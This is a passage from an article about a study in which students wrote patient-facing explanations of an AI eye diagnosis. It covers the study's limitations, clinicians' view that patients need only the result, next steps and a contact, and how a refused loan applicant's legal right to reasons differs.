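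The researchers made these judgments themselves and didn't test the explanations on nurses or patients. They had interviewed both groups beforehand, but may still have been stricter than real readers. Students also differ from professional teams, which may have access to doctors and designers. But the students had more recent training in explanation methods than many working developers, and some resented the task. One wrote that engineers should spend "more time working on actual systems than writing up documentation".

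A few students wrote suitable explanations. The best ones stated the diagnosis in plain words, described how serious it was and told the patient to see a specialist. But the clinicians Nahar and colleagues consulted thought even these contained too much, and would have left out the marked photograph. By their professional norms, a patient needs the result, what to do next and whom to contact with questions. The policy also requires telling the patient what personal data was used.

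That would be a short explanation with no feature scores or rules. It may suit a patient who is about to see a specialist, since the specialist can examine the eye again and answer questions. A refused loan applicant usually has no such expert to ask, and both US and EU law entitle her to more than the result. Her letter would also have to give the reasons, in words tested with people like her.
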